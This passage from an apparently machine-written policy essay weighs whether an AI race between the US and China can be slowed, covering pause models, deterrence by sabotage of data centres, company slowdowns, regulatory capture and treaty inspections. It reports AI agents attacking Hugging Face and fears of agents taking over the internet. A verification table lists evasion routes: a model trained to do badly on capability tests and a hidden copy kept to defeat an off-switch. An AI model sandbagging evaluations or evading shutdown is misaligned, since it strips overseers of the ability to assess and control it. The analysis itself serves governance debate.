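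Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a pause makes development safer. They put the risk of catastrophe at 15% for a country that races. In a stripped-down version of their model, a country that is sure to win if it races, and gets nothing if it pauses, should race if:

0.85 > 0.15 × C

Here C is how bad the catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, and the country should pause only if C is more than about 5.7. In the full model, closely matched rivals are the most likely to race. A country with a clear lead may prefer to pause while the one behind it races to catch up. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive to both. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but think it is growing as people take the risk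 more seriously. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

These models give different results on whether one country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it. American restraint would probably do some of both. Chinese developers learn from American AI models, so an American slowdown would slow them too, though less than an agreement would.

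### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a country racing for superintelligence would invite attack, but they think this threat could prevent the race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that helped to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other during the Cold War. A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the training data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of the rival's data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. Burying a data centre would offer only limited protection and could make construction take three to five times as long.

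They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because no country could be sure the others had stopped. They also reject a secret American project to build superintelligence first. China could see the site from space, and many of the best researchers would be Chinese citizens, so Beijing would have warning and a reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason to reach an agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to restrain countries without one. But their recommendations overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance what they would attack and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of war may be enough to enforce a treaty.

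*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it and could lead to war. Spies would also have to recognise the dangerous moment early enough to act. That would be difficult if the decisive progress came from AI doing research in existing data centres, since there would be no new construction to photograph.

Deterrence also leaves the public out of the decision. If an assembly allowed a developer to build superintelligence under strict conditions, a foreign military could still destroy the project. If the assembly refused and its government secretly went ahead, citizens would have to rely on a hostile intelligence service to detect the project.

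### How much would developers slow down on their own?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped write the statement.

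On 12 September Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in AI development because he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Less than three weeks later their companies signed the voluntary White House accord. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and government power to block training or releases.

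Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before each new step. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

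Companies have sometimes slowed down despite competition. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in August it said it would slow work on its Astra model because of security concerns. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by six weeks. These delays fit the race model, in which a leader can use part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a few weeks when it is a few months ahead.

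The gap between what Anthropic does and what it wants the law to require is the best indication of how much competition limits voluntary restraint. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, has promised to wait only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might need only six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case Anthropic's waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

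The gap may not be entirely due to competition. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a first step, and a short wait also costs it less money. Its investors did not seem alarmed, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Events in September give his argument some support. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. But letting evaluators in slows a company only a little, and competition for staff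 is less likely to persuade a company to wait three months while its rivals carry on.

### When is competition an excuse?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who launched xAI the same year. No leading developer paused. Each company could honestly say that pausing alone would achieve little, but it could still have supported a law that bound them all.

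That suggests a way to tell whether competition is a real obstacle or an excuse. Someone who resists a rule only because of competition should welcome it once it binds their rivals too. They should also be willing to give something up to stay ahead of those rivals.

The developers' fear of one another looks real by the first part of this test, since several of them have asked for a law that would bind them all. But the leading company has an extra reason to want everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial races lead to dangerous shortcuts and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning this one. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

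David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He says the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would overwhelm makers of small specialised models. This is a good objection to applying the same rules to everyone, but Congress could largely answer it by exempting developers who spend less than a certain amount on training. Small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous, however, as VandeHei and Allen note. Sacks's argument is about domestic competition between companies, so it doesn't show that rules would help China.

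The claim that safety rules would help China is much weaker when used against state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump cited the race with America's adversaries when he signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

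Colorado's law on automated decisions has little to do with building superintelligence before China. Complying with California's SB 53 is a trivial expense for companies that spend billions of dollars on training. Complying with fifty different laws would be a real burden, especially for small companies. That is a reason to pass one good national law, which the ban in the House bill did not include.

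The government's policy on chips also fails the second part of the test. Three days before signing the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same contradiction among opponents of any AI restrictions, who warn that rules would let China win but would sell China the chips it needs to catch up. Anthropic's position is more consistent, because it wants both a slowdown and tighter limits on chip sales. In the race model, limiting a rival's chips increases Δ, which gives the leader more room for safety.

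Even so, fear of China hasn't always stopped Washington from restricting AI. Trump warned in September that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). But Nolan also reports that government restrictions suspended or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Officials accepted a delay when they saw a specific danger, such as a model that could hack widely used software.

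The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes candidates who want strict AI rules and argues that such rules would help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Brockman was an early backer of the fund, though he now calls for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The main competition here is between companies that want different laws, and their spending lets both sides reach far more voters than any citizens' assembly could.

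The money did not produce a Congress that opposes regulation. Democrats won both houses in November, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, says members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" rules. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that prefers a lighter approach. Any law would still have to survive a presidential veto. Congress will also have to decide whether a national law should set minimum rules that states could exceed or should override state laws (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*).

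### Would a ban on superintelligence help China?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Most proposals for a pause do not require public support. This one included no method for measuring it, and a survey, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could produce different results.

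The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence of Chinese ambitions, it pointed to the roadmap to superintelligence announced by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, and his company's planned investment of more than $53 billion. The objection is a serious one to an American ban that left China free to continue, but it doesn't apply to a ban that bound both countries, so its force depends on whether such an agreement is possible.

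James O'Sullivan and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, argue that talk of an inevitable race shuts the public out. If somebody is bound to build superintelligence, they say, the only question left is who builds it first, and the companies seem the natural ones to answer it. Karpf also argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because laws determine which uses of a technology make money.

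Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma suggests how such talk could become self-fulfilling. A country that would hold back if its rival did will race once it is convinced the rival will race. In their illustration, a drop from 15% to 10% in its confidence that the rival will hold back is enough. Politicians have exaggerated such threats before. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have far fewer long-range missiles than the United States.

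The reply is that Chinese developers are only months behind and would keep improving their models if American companies stopped. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

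O'Sullivan and Torres are right that people often use inevitability to avoid a debate, but dropping the word would not make Chinese developers stop. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side makes: competition would put the United States at a disadvantage if it paused for long without China. That does not justify refusing to ask the public, or rejecting rules that barely slow anyone down.

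### What could an agreement require, and who would check it?

Competition between American companies is the easier part to deal with. One federal law could bind all five of the leading developers without any other country's consent. The main drawback is that the US would lose some of its lead over China. A 90-day delay would use up most of a three-month lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed.

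The United States and China would also need an agreement that each could verify. Amodei's September plan included coordination with China on safety, and the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Some limits would be much easier to check than others:

| Rule | What inspectors would examine | How a developer might cheat |
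|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | Electricity use, chips and buildings | Split the run between sites, or find a more efficient method |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Records of everything the model does inside the company | Use an unfinished version, or falsify the records |
| A limit on capability | Results of tests | Train the model to do badly on them |
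| No operation without a working off-switch | A rehearsed shutdown | Keep a hidden copy |

Satellites and electricity meters could detect most violations of the first rule, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres. Detecting violations of the other rules requires people inside the company. The 60- to 90-day wait, for instance, would have little effect if nobody could see which model was writing the research code.

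Countries often refuse such access because inspectors might learn too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be relatively easy to monitor in this way, because it would look different from ordinary commercial AI and no country's economy would depend on it yet.

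The claim that AI development can be monitored was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies can use the same chips to serve customers, train models and run AI researchers, so the most dangerous activity might look like ordinary business from outside. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

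Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system do the inspection, an idea they call speculative. The system could read a company's code on site and report only whether the company had complied. Both countries would have to trust that the system had no hidden loyalty to the other, so they might need to build and test it together.

Older treaties show how much inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union signed it while expanding a huge secret weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Very few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips in much the same way. But unlike a missile, a model can be copied in minutes, and counting chips would not reveal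 what they were running.

An imperfect agreement could still be worth having if both countries feared a disaster enough. Either would be more likely to sign if it could leave once the other cheated. An assembly could plan for this by choosing two sets of limits, strict ones for while rivals keep to similar rules and looser ones for if they don't. Competition could then weaken the rules only as far as the public had already agreed. Inspectors, rather than officials who want to race, should decide when a rival has broken the agreement. Otherwise, a false claim like the missile gap could release everyone from the strict limits.
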